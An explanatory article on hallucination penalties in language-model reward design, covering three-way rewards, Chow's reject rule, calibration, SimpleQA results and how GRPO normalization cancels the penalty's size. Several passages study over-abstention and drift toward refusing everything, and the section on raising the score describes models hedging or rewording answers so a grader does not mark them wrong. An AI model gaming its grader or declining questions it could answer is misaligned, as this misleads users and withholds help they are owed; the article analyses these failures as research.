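# Hallucination penalties in language model training: effects on calibration, refusal and hedging

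## What a hallucination penalty is, and why it was proposed

A hallucination penalty is a term in a language model's training reward that makes a wrong answer score worse than "I don't know". It is meant to discourage guessing. A hallucination, in this usage, is a false statement presented as fact, but most experiments count any attempted answer that a grader marks wrong as a hallucination.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. The correct title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and the other two chatbots also gave wrong titles. None of them replied "I don't know", which was also a possible answer.

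A binary reward only separates correct answers from everything else, so a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance score the same. A three-way reward, often called ternary, gives separate values to correct answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance. The size of the penalty, written λ, is the number of points lost for a wrong answer.

| Reply | Binary reward | Three-way reward, λ = 1 | Three-way reward, λ = 3 |
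|---|---|---|---|
| The right title | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An invented title | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing the right title. Under the binary reward, a guess scores 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is the better choice. With λ = 1, a guess scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, so "I don't know" becomes the better reply. The value of λ determines how likely the model must be to be correct for answering to score higher on average than "I don't know". For λ = 1, the probability must be above 50%.

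### Where the reward enters training

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then adapt it in further stages, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to make reference answers to questions more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, a program or a second model scores each one against the known answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This score is called the reward, and a hallucination penalty changes only the reward.

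Neither stage favours abstention by default. Supervised fine-tuning on questions that all come with answers gives the model only examples of answering. Reinforcement learning with a binary reward scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the result on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. Before further training, and without access to retrieved documents, the model got 40.1% of questions right and 44.5% wrong, and left about 15% unanswered. After supervised fine-tuning it got 28.9% right and 71.1% wrong. After reinforcement learning with a binary reward it got 42.8% right and 57.2% wrong. Abstention disappeared in both cases. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points but errors by 12.7.

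### The argument that accuracy scoring rewards guessing

The case for penalising errors owes much of its recent prominence to a paper by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, who released it as a preprint in September 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. All but Vempala, who is at Georgia Tech, did the work at OpenAI. The revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), presents an argument in two steps, one about pretraining and one about scoring.

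Pretrained language models make errors even when their training text contains none. The proof compares generating valid text with the apparently easier task of telling valid text from invalid. Any language model can serve as a classifier for the second task by counting as valid every text to which it assigns more than a certain small probability. The classifier is then tested on a mixture in which half the texts are valid and the other half are invalid texts picked at random.

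- If the classifier accepts a false text, the model gives that text a fairly high probability and will therefore sometimes generate it.
- If the classifier rejects a true text, the model gives that text a low probability. A well-fitted model gives low-probability texts, taken together, about the weight they have in the training data. Since few of the texts in that group are true, most of the weight falls on false ones.

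Adding the two cases gives a generation error rate of at least about twice the misclassification rate. Two corrections loosen this bound, but they are small when false texts far outnumber true ones and when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text.

A model cannot work out a birthday that is missing from its training data, because no pattern connects names to dates. For arbitrary facts like this, the theorem implies that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, Kalai and colleagues expect errors on at least 20% of birthdays. The exact bound subtracts some further terms, of which the purely statistical ones come to about one percentage point with a billion training examples and 364 wrong dates per person. Models rarely get country capitals wrong,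 because training text repeats them many times.

The analysis covers only models fresh from pretraining, and its birthday estimate also assumes that every answer is random and independent of the others. Hallucination is not inevitable after pretraining. The preprint gives the example of a system that would never hallucinate because it looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and replies "I don't know" to anything else. The remaining question is why post-training does not bring models closer to that behaviour.

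Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because of how benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models, are scored. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. An abstention scores zero, while a guess scores, on average, its probability of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the preprint, gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it doesn't know. A guess of "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best reply under any binary grading, whatever the model believes about the answer.

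The argument therefore depends on how common binary grading is. The preprint examined ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an admission of ignorance might score 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing factual errors might score 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to select data, architectures and algorithms, so a technique that removes many errors but also loses a few correct answers appears to make the model worse.

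### Two models on SimpleQA

The results of two 2025 OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show how much an accuracy score can leave out. OpenAI published one set of figures in September 2025, and the other comes from a rerun for the *Nature* paper. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model and source | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right among answered | Score with λ = 1, per 100 questions |
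|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, OpenAI | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% | −4 |
| o4-mini, OpenAI | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% | −51 |
| GPT-5-mini, Kalai and colleagues | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, Kalai and colleagues | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% | −56.2 |

On accuracy, o4-mini wins both times, by two points and by almost five. It also makes about three times as many errors or more.

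The rerun included a check on whether o4-mini simply knew more. When the prompt gave no credit for abstaining and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini declined almost no questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini under the same instruction, and its errors rose to 76.7%. The two models thus had similar knowledge, and most of the earlier gap came from willingness to guess. GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions in every hundred than before and got about 6 more right, so it was correct on roughly one in ten of the questions it had previously declined.

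But in the last column, where λ = 1, both models score below zero, so a model that refused every question would outscore them both.

### From evaluation to training

Kalai and colleagues wrote mainly about evaluation, and their argument is about incentives. They did not train a model with a penalty or measure how strongly leaderboards shape developers' decisions. They proposed keeping the existing benchmarks and stating in each question how errors will count, which they tried on four frontier models. They traced the penalty itself to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a recognition system should decline to decide. Several large examinations, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have also deducted marks for wrong answers.

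Other researchers added the penalty to the training reward. Wei and colleagues set the penalty, λ, to 1. Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, proposed setting λ according to how serious mistakes are, and suggested 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, varied the penalty from question to question and stated it in the prompt. He, He and colleagues (2026) later reworked this approach in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*.

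A hallucination penalty in a test score affects how existing models are ranked, but a penalty in a training reward changes the model itself, and the training algorithm may not produce the behaviour that would score best. Evidence on whether it does comes mostly from preprints, and from open models of roughly 1.5 to 32 billion parameters answering questions with a single checkable answer. The results may not apply to the largest commercial systems or to long, open-ended replies.

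### The basic measures

Suppose a model receives 100 questions. It answers 45 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and says "I don't know" to the other 40.

- **Abstention** is a reply that declines to answer. There are 40 here. "Refusal" means the same thing in this context and has nothing to do with declining harmful requests.
- **Coverage** is the share of questions that the model answers, here 60%.
- **Accuracy on answered questions** is the share of attempted answers that are right: 45 out of 60, or 75%. Plain accuracy, over all 100 questions, is 45%.
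- **Stated confidence** is the probability of being correct that the model itself reports, as in "Canberra, 90% confident".
- **Calibration** is agreement between confidence and results. If the model attaches 70% confidence to 20 of its answers, 14 of those should be right.

Papers calculate error rates from different totals, so comparing them takes care. The 15 wrong answers are 15% of all questions and 25% of attempted answers. Wei and colleagues report hallucination as a share of all questions, while He and colleagues define accuracy as a share of attempted answers. A model can raise its accuracy on attempted answers by answering only the questions it is most likely to get right, even if it becomes far less useful, so that accuracy needs to be read together with coverage.

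A model over-abstains when it declines questions that it would have answered correctly often enough to score better, on average, than by abstaining. The only way to tell whether any of the 40 abstentions above were of this kind is to make the model answer anyway, as the rerun on SimpleQA in effect did.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

In the older sense, calibration concerns probabilities. Kalai and colleagues borrow the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. The same standard applies to a model that attaches percentages to its answers.

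A model can be well calibrated in this sense and still hallucinate. If all its answers were wrong and it gave each one 0% confidence, it would have no calibration error. If all its answers were right instead, still with 0% confidence, it would never hallucinate but would have the worst possible calibration error. Kalai and colleagues use these two extremes to argue against treating calibration error as a measure of hallucination, particularly where users ignore warnings of low confidence.

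The newer sense concerns what the model does, and doesn't require it to report a number. The 2025 preprint uses the term "behavioral calibration" for answering when the probability of being correct exceeds a given threshold and abstaining otherwise. Wu and colleagues turn this into two conditions. With a threshold of 75%, more than 75% of the model's answers must be correct, and fewer than 75% of the questions it declined must be ones it could have answered correctly. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 48 (80%) right, and could have got 8 (20%) of the 40 declined questions right. It meets both conditions. If it could have got 32 (80%) of those 40 right, it would have failed the second condition by abstaining too often.

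These conditions apply to averages, so they are easier to satisfy than the rule behind them. A model could have 100% confidence in half its answers and 60% in the rest, and pass with an average of 80%, even though it should have declined to give the 60% answers.

Accurate stated confidence gives more information than a decision to answer or abstain. If a model reports 80% confidence, a user can decide whether to accept its answer at a threshold of 50% or 90%, but some rule outside the model has to make that comparison. A model trained with a single fixed penalty makes the decision itself, but only for one threshold. "Calibrated" in a paper's title can mean either that a model states its confidence accurately or that it answers and abstains correctly for a given threshold, and doing one well does not establish that it does the other well.

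Both senses also leave out much of ordinary speech. "Sometime in autumn" is a useful answer to a question about a birthday if it is true, and it is much less likely to be wrong than "September 30". A grader that recognises only right, wrong and "I don't know" has no obvious way to score it. A model under penalty can therefore also lower its error count by hedging, either by adding words of doubt or by making the answer too vague to mark wrong easily.

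A fall in errors after penalty training doesn't show that a model has become more accurate, since it may only be refusing more or answering more vaguely. Early findings differ. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without severe losses elsewhere, particularly in larger models, while *KARL* (2026) reports that existing methods of this type cause excessive refusals and lower accuracy. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that, under certain conditions, such training drifts toward refusing everything. They prefer to have the model answer every question in training, reward it for reporting its confidence accurately, and decide whether to withhold an answer only when the model is in use. It is not yet settled whether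 penalties mainly increase accuracy, refusal or vagueness, or whether rewarding accurate confidence works better.

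## The rule a penalty sets for answering or abstaining

The behaviour that scores best under a hallucination penalty follows from a short calculation. Let q be the probability that the model's answer to a question is correct. An answer earns 1 point with probability q and loses λ points with probability 1 − q, so its expected score is

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

An abstention scores 0, so answering is the better choice when (1 + λ)q is greater than λ, that is, when q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The answer threshold, t, is λ/(1 + λ). When q equals t, both replies have the same expected score and the model may give either.

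A single answer is either right or wrong, so q describes a group of questions on which the model is equally well informed. If q is 0.8, the model answers 80% of them correctly.

A developer who wants a model to answer only when its confidence is above a threshold t sets the penalty λ to t/(1 − t). The penalty rises steeply as the threshold nears 1, from 4 at a threshold of 0.8 to 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. Kalai and colleagues point out that OpenAI's published specification for its models only ranks the outcomes, with a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any positive λ fits that ranking, whether the threshold is 0.01 or 0.99, so someone still has to choose the value.

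### Chow's reject rule

The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1957) studied machines that read characters and could reject one instead of guessing. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) set out the optimum rejection rule and the relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

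*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) later stated the rule in terms of losses, with a loss of 1 for an error and c for a rejection. The best classifier gives its most probable label if that label's probability is above 1 − c, and otherwise rejects the input. A rejection loss of 0.2 thus corresponds to a threshold of 0.8 and a penalty of 4.

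Chow also worked out how many errors each further rejection removes. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the first rejections remove the most errors and later ones remove fewer and fewer. This happens because a small rise in the threshold t adds abstentions only on questions where q is close to t. At t = 0.5, ten further abstentions remove about five wrong answers and five right ones, while at t = 0.9 they remove about one wrong answer and nine right ones. He et al. observed a similar pattern when they raised a trained model's threshold on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. Wrong answers fell much faster than right ones, particularly at low thresholds.

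### The same rule as credit for abstaining

A scoring rule can also give credit for abstaining and score wrong answers as zero. Kalai and colleagues call a penalty of λ "strategically equivalent" to a credit of t for abstaining. With λ = 3, a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer score 1, 0 and −3. Adding 3 to each score and dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.75 and 0. Because every score changes in the same way, the reply with the higher expected score stays the same. Kalai and colleagues prefer the credit version because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of a point, guessing has the higher expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

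Some papers use other versions of the rule. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t points for a right answer and deducts t for a wrong one, so the expected score for answering is q − t. *Honesty over Accuracy* describes experiments that fix the score for a wrong answer at −1 and vary the score for abstaining. The rules in the four rows below all set a threshold of 0.75.

| Version | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Expected score of answering |
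|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −3 | 4q − 3 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | q |
| Both scores scaled down | 0.25 | 0 | −0.75 | q − 0.75 |
| Errors fixed at −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 2q − 1 |

The versions lead to the same decision on any one question, but they can affect training differently if a developer mixes questions with different thresholds, because a penalty of 99 on one question can outweigh penalties of 1 on many others. He et al. scale their rewards down at high thresholds for this reason.

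### Four questions at three penalties

Suppose a model's chances of answering four questions correctly are 30%, 60%, 80% and 95%. The table gives the expected score for answering each one. Bold marks the questions the model should answer, and the lower rows assume it answers only those.

| | λ = 1 (t = 0.5) | λ = 3 (t = 0.75) | λ = 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| q = 0.6 | **0.2** | −0.6 | −3.0 |
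| q = 0.8 | **0.6** | **0.2** | −1.0 |
| q = 0.95 | **0.9** | **0.8** | **0.5** |
| Total expected score | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Expected right answers | 2.35 | 1.75 | 0.95 |
| Expected wrong answers | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 78% | 87.5% | 95% |

A model that answered all four would get 2.65 right and 1.35 wrong on average. Its average score would be 1.3 with λ = 1, but −9.5 with λ = 9.

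Accuracy on answered questions rises from 78% to 95% only because the model answers fewer questions. As the penalty grows, the model also loses more right answers for each error it avoids. Raising λ from 1 to 3 removes 0.4 expected errors and 0.6 right answers, while raising it from 3 to 9 removes 0.2 errors and 0.8 right answers.

### The accuracy guarantee and its assumptions

In each column, accuracy on answered questions is higher than the threshold. He and colleagues show that this holds in general for an ideal model. If every question the model answers has a q above t, the average q over those questions is also above t. With λ = 3, for instance, at least 75% of the answers should be right.

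He and colleagues describe this as idealized behaviour, not an empirical guarantee. It holds only if the model decides using the true q and always follows the rule, even on kinds of question that were absent from training. The guarantee also concerns an expected value, so a small batch of answers can fall below the threshold by chance, and it does not ensure any level of coverage.

The assumptions can fail badly. He and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to follow thresholds given in the prompt, and tested it at ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy on answered questions never fell short of the threshold. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, it could answer only about 5% correctly, and the average shortfall was 38 percentage points.

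A developer might prefer to set a target for accuracy or coverage instead of a penalty. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the best strategy for each of these aims is to answer when the risk of error is below some cutoff and abstain when it is above, but the cutoffs differ. A target of 75% accuracy on answered questions is less strict than a penalty of 3 because it applies only to the average. In the example above, a model with that target could also answer the 60% question, which it should decline with λ = 3.

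### When the model misjudges its chances

Suppose λ = 3, so a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. If a model assigns its answer an 80% chance of being right, its estimated score for answering is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points, so it answers. If the true chance is 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, and the model loses an average of 0.6 points per question by answering instead of abstaining.

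The same misjudgement does not lower the model's score at the other two penalties. Both 60% and 80% are above the threshold when λ = 1, so the model is right to answer, and below it when λ = 9, so it is right to abstain. An error in the model's confidence affects its score only when the threshold lies between that confidence and the actual probability that the answer is correct, which here means a penalty between 1.5 and 4.

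Underconfidence also loses points, but usually fewer. If a model's confidence in an answer is 60% but its true chance of being correct is 80%, it abstains at λ = 3 and forgoes 0.2 points on average. An underconfident model forgoes at most 1 point, by declining a question it would certainly have answered correctly, while an overconfident model can lose λ points by answering a question it was certain to get wrong.

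*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* likewise notes that the scoring rule creates an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its true probability of success. The problem also arises in pattern recognition, where *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes using a different threshold for each class of input and reports better results with this method on remote-sensing images.

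That remedy changes the cutoff but doesn't correct the probabilities. Penalty training could have a similar effect. A model that keeps losing points on a certain kind of question can improve its score by abstaining on those questions, without lowering its estimate from 80% to 60%.

### What the rule leaves open

A model can follow the rule without accurate probabilities, as long as it correctly judges whether each question's q is above or below the threshold. With λ = 1, it should answer both a question with q = 0.55 and one with q = 0.99. The first answer has a 45% chance of being wrong and the second a 1% chance, but a user can't tell from the model's decision to answer which is more reliable.

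Charoenphakdee and colleagues train classifiers to decide whether to answer or abstain without estimating probabilities. If the threshold is 0.8, they note, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. Franc and colleagues show that a score that isn't a probability is good enough if it ranks inputs correctly by risk and the cutoff is in the right place.

A model can therefore follow the rule perfectly and still state its confidence inaccurately. If it adds "99% confident" to both of the answers above, it gets the same reward as if it had added accurate figures, because the three-way reward doesn't depend on stated confidence. To change that, a developer has to score the stated confidence too, for example by averaging the penalty over all thresholds. This yields the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome.

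Some evidence suggests that models' decisions to answer or abstain don't always match their stated confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated in words with a measure calculated from their internal probabilities and adjusted to match their accuracy. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, stated confidence scored only 0.53 to 0.60 at separating right from wrong answers, while the internal measure scored 0.63 to 0.75. Each measure carried some information about when the models would abstain that the other lacked. These results don't show that a penalty widens the gap between decisions and stated confidence.

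A model's stated confidence can also contain useful information that its decisions to answer or abstain do not reflect. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes RiskEval, a test by Wang and colleagues (2026) in which models abstained at almost the same rate whatever penalty the prompt stated. Applying a threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards gave better scores.

### Three ways to raise the score

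Suppose a model answers a question wrongly and loses 3 points. It can do better in three ways:

- **Learn the answer.** The score rises from −3 to 1, a gain of 4 points. A true statement replaces a false one, so this is a gain in truthfulness and in knowledge.
- **Abstain.** The score rises to 0, a gain of 3 points. The model makes one false statement fewer but knows no more than before. "I don't know" is truthful if the model really was unsure. If it would usually have got the question right, the reply is misleading as well as unhelpful.
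- **Phrase the answer so that the grader does not mark it wrong.** The gain is 3 points if the grader takes the reply for an abstention and 4 if it accepts the reply as correct. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes pass long answers that are wrong. A false answer that gets through in this way is as false as before. A vaguer answer, such as "sometime in autumn" for a birthday, may be true.

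The reward depends only on the grader's verdict, so a real improvement gets the same reward as a change of wording that produces the same verdict.

The penalty also determines how much of the possible gain a model can get by abstaining, without learning the answer. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one gains 1 + λ points, and replacing it with an abstention gains λ. Abstaining therefore gets λ/(1 + λ) of the possible gain, which equals the threshold t. This share is zero with a binary reward, half with λ = 1, and 90% with λ = 9. A right answer always scores one point more than an abstention, but that point becomes a smaller part of the possible gain as the penalty grows.

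## How reinforcement learning turns the penalty into an update

A model in training learns only from the rewards its own replies receive; it does not calculate expected scores. Wei et al., Wu et al. and He et al. all use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO compares each reply only with other replies to the same question, in a way that can stop the size of the penalty from affecting the update.

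### One GRPO step

For each question in a batch, GRPO goes through five steps:

1. The model produces a group of replies to the question. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random. He and colleagues use groups of eight.
2. A grader gives each reply a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they spread around the mean. The result is the reply's advantage.
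5. It makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and replies with a negative advantage less probable. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push.

In short, advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of five replies to a mathematics problem, three right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0). The mean, which estimates the reward the model usually gets on this question, is 0.6, and the standard deviation is 0.49. A reply's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so each right reply has an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22. If four of the five replies had been right, each right reply would have had an advantage of only +0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation puts questions with different ranges of reward on a common scale.

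GRPO applies the same advantage to every word of a reply, including any reasoning before the answer. It also limits how far one update can change the probabilities, and many versions add a term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

### Why a binary reward cannot teach abstention

Wei and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two rewards with a group of two replies, an abstention and a wrong answer. Under a binary reward, both get the same score, which is therefore the mean, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. Under a three-way reward with λ = 1, the abstention scores 0 and the wrong answer −1. The mean is −0.5, so the abstention has a positive advantage and the wrong answer a negative one.

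A binary reward also produces a signal when the group contains a right answer, but that signal does not distinguish abstentions from errors. The table gives the advantages in a group of eight replies, with two right answers, two abstentions and four errors.

| Reply | Binary reward | Three-way, λ = 1 | Three-way, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +1.51 | +1.10 |
| "I don't know" | −0.58 | +0.30 | +0.89 |
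| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.90 | −1.00 |

Under a binary reward, an abstention's advantage is negative if the group contains a right answer and zero if it doesn't. This is why abstention disappeared when Wei and colleagues trained with this reward.

Wei and colleagues distinguish two types of group under the three-way reward. A pro-abstention group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, so the abstentions are the best replies. An anti-abstention group contains abstentions and at least one right answer. During training, the share of abstentions rose in pro-abstention groups and fell in anti-abstention groups, as they intended.

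The name "anti-abstention" is not quite accurate for every such group. The group in the table contains right answers, yet its abstentions have a positive advantage. An abstention scores 0, so its advantage is negative only when the group's mean reward is above 0, which happens when the share of attempted answers that are right exceeds the answer threshold t. In the table, two of the six attempted answers are right, or 33%, which is below the thresholds of 50% for λ = 1 and 90% for λ = 9. GRPO thus applies something close to Chow's rule within each group, using the accuracy of a few sampled answers in place of the true probability q.

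### How the division cancels the size of the penalty

Suppose a group contains only two different rewards, a higher one, H, and a lower one, L. Let ρ be the share of replies that get the higher reward. The mean is ρH + (1 − ρ)L, so:

- each reply with the higher reward is (1 − ρ)(H − L) above the mean;
- each reply with the lower reward is ρ(H − L) below it;
- the standard deviation is (H − L)√(ρ(1 − ρ)).

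All three expressions contain the gap H − L, so it cancels in the division. As He and colleagues show, the advantages are

√((1 − ρ)/ρ) for the higher reward and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for the lower one.

When a group of replies has only two distinct rewards, advantages normalized by the group's standard deviation depend on how many replies got each reward, but not on how far apart the rewards are. In a group of abstentions and wrong answers, that gap is the penalty λ, so the size of λ doesn't affect the advantages.

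Take a group of eight with two abstentions and six wrong answers, so that ρ is 0.25.

| | λ = 1 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Group mean | −0.75 | −6.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 3.90 |
| Abstention, without the division | +0.75 | +6.75 |
| Wrong answer, without the division | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| Abstention, with the division | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| Wrong answer, with the division | −0.58 | −0.58 |

With the division, raising the penalty from 1 to 9 does not change the update from this group. The same is true of a group of right and wrong answers, where the rewards differ by 1 + λ. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has only two replies, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

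When a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, the advantages still depend on λ, but in a distorted way. In the earlier group with two right answers, raising λ from 1 to 9 changes the advantage of a wrong answer only from −0.90 to −1.00. The other advantages change more, with abstentions rising from +0.30 to +0.89 and right answers falling from +1.51 to +1.10. This happens because all the replies share one mean and one standard deviation, so changing the reward for one kind of reply alters the advantages of the others.

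*TIAR* (2026) calls this the coupling problem. It tested a reward for abstaining that increases with question difficulty. On hard questions, the larger reward raised the group's mean reward and weakened the signal for right answers, which are rare there and most worth reinforcing. Accuracy was 0.76% lower than with the ordinary three-way reward, while a combined measure of how well the model chose when to abstain improved by only 0.15%.

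Groups with all three kinds of reply were also rare from the start when He and colleagues trained a model with penalties that varied from question to question, and they became rarer during training. Most groups came to have a single reward value, and most of the others had two. Doubling the group size to 16 did not lead the model to distinguish between the penalties.

### The effective penalty of one

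The size of the penalty matters because training adds up the updates from many groups of replies. Suppose that in a group of eight replies to one question, the model abstains in seven and answers in one. If the answer is right, the update favours answering, and if it is wrong, the update favours abstaining. The penalty is supposed to determine how much more a wrong answer counts than a right one.

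Without the division, a right answer in such a group has an advantage of 0.875 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.875λ, so a wrong answer counts λ times as much as a right one. With the division, the advantages are +2.65 and −2.65 for any λ. The table shows the effect at λ = 4.5, where the answer threshold is 0.82.

| The group's single answer | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
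| Advantage if right | +0.88 | +2.65 |
| Advantage if wrong | −3.94 | −2.65 |
| Average advantage if q = 0.7 | −0.57 | +1.06 |
| Average advantage is zero at | q = 0.82 | q = 0.5 |

At λ = 4.5, the model should decline a question that it would answer correctly 70% of the time. The average update discourages answering such a question if the division is left out, but encourages answering it if the division is included.

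Che and colleagues prove this result for groups of any size G. When answers are so rare that a group almost never contains more than one, a lone answer has an advantage of √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. The average advantage is (2q − 1)√(G − 1), which is positive whenever q is above 0.5. Every designed penalty then acts like a penalty of 1. At λ = 4.5, training pushes the model to answer questions with q between 0.50 and 0.82, although the reward was designed to make it decline them. With a penalty below 1, training instead discourages some answers that the reward was designed to encourage. At λ = 0.25, the model should answer whenever q is above 0.2, but the updates discourage answering when q is below 0.5.

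This shift depends on how often the model answers. Che and colleagues find that in large groups with several answers among many abstentions, the division changes the speed of learning but not the threshold. For a question with q = 0.7, the updates therefore reduce answering when it is fairly common and increase it when it is very rare, so the share of replies that attempt an answer settles at an intermediate level instead of reaching zero. In large groups, this level is roughly inversely proportional to the group size, so a setting that developers usually choose for other reasons affects how often the model guesses.

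The shift is better established as a mathematical result than as a description of full training runs. Che and colleagues checked the formula by calculating every possible group outcome for penalties of 1, 2, 4.5 and 9. They then trained a four-parameter component that used a signal from a frozen language model with 1.5 billion parameters to decide whether to answer. When answers were rare, the updates were the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9, as predicted. But when they trained whole language models, they used a method without the division, so those runs do not test the shift. Their analysis also leaves out some details of GRPO as used in practice, such as the limit on the size of each update.

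When He and colleagues added the division to their own method, the model abstained at almost the same rate whether its target was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. This is evidence from whole models that the penalty's size is lost, but not that the threshold becomes exactly 0.5.

The shift makes no difference when λ = 1, because the designed and effective penalties are the same. Wei and colleagues and *TIAR* both used this value and reduced errors without runaway refusal, so their results provide little evidence about whether the same method would follow a penalty of 4 or 9.

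### Groups in which every reply gets the same reward

If all eight replies are "I don't know", every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0, and the group has no effect on whether the model answers. This is a problem when the model has begun to decline a question that it could answer well, because training can correct this only if the model sometimes answers.

Che and colleagues calculate that if the model attempts an answer in one reply out of a thousand, 99.2% of groups of eight replies consist entirely of abstentions, compared with 77.4% of groups of 256. The larger groups are about 28 times as likely to contain an answer, but they require 32 times as many replies.

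The same thing happens when all the replies are wrong. Every reward is then −λ, which is also the mean, so a penalty of 100 has no more effect than a penalty of 1. If a model abstains on a question in 1% of its replies and answers wrongly in the rest, about 92% of groups of eight will contain only wrong answers. GRPO can reinforce abstention on a question only if the model already abstains on it sometimes, or learns to do so from other questions. The Llama model that Wei and colleagues trained already declined some questions, so there were abstentions to reinforce.

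One common response is to discard groups whose answers all receive the same reward and sample new ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three algorithms by how they treat the standard deviation of a group's rewards. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO omits the division, and DAPO discards groups where it is zero.

Discarding these groups makes each training step more productive, but Che and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the average update per generated reply. With one answer per thousand replies and groups of eight, the model has to generate about 125 groups to find one that contains an answer. The step that uses this group has about 125 times the average effect, but it requires about 125 times as many generated replies. The update's direction also stays the same. Nearly all the remaining groups contain a single answer, so the effective penalty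 is still 1.

Developers limit how many replies the algorithm may generate for each step. When useful groups are too rare, the algorithm cannot fill a batch within that limit and training stalls. Che and colleagues had this problem when they tried to test resampling on real questions, because groups with identical rewards used up the sampling budget from the first step.

### Training without the division

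Leaving out the division restores the size of the penalty in groups with two different rewards, so He and colleagues removed it and kept only the subtraction of the mean. The change does nothing for groups with identical rewards, where there is no difference to restore.

Another reason to remove the division is that it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all replies get the same reward, as *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains. In that paper's experiments, removing the division improved results when the rewards were noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and free of noise. He and colleagues likewise found that it had almost no effect on accuracy with a binary reward: 58.2% of answers were right without the division and 58.5% with it. A binary reward has no penalty size for the division to remove, so a developer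 could use the division for ordinary accuracy training without noticing any problem.

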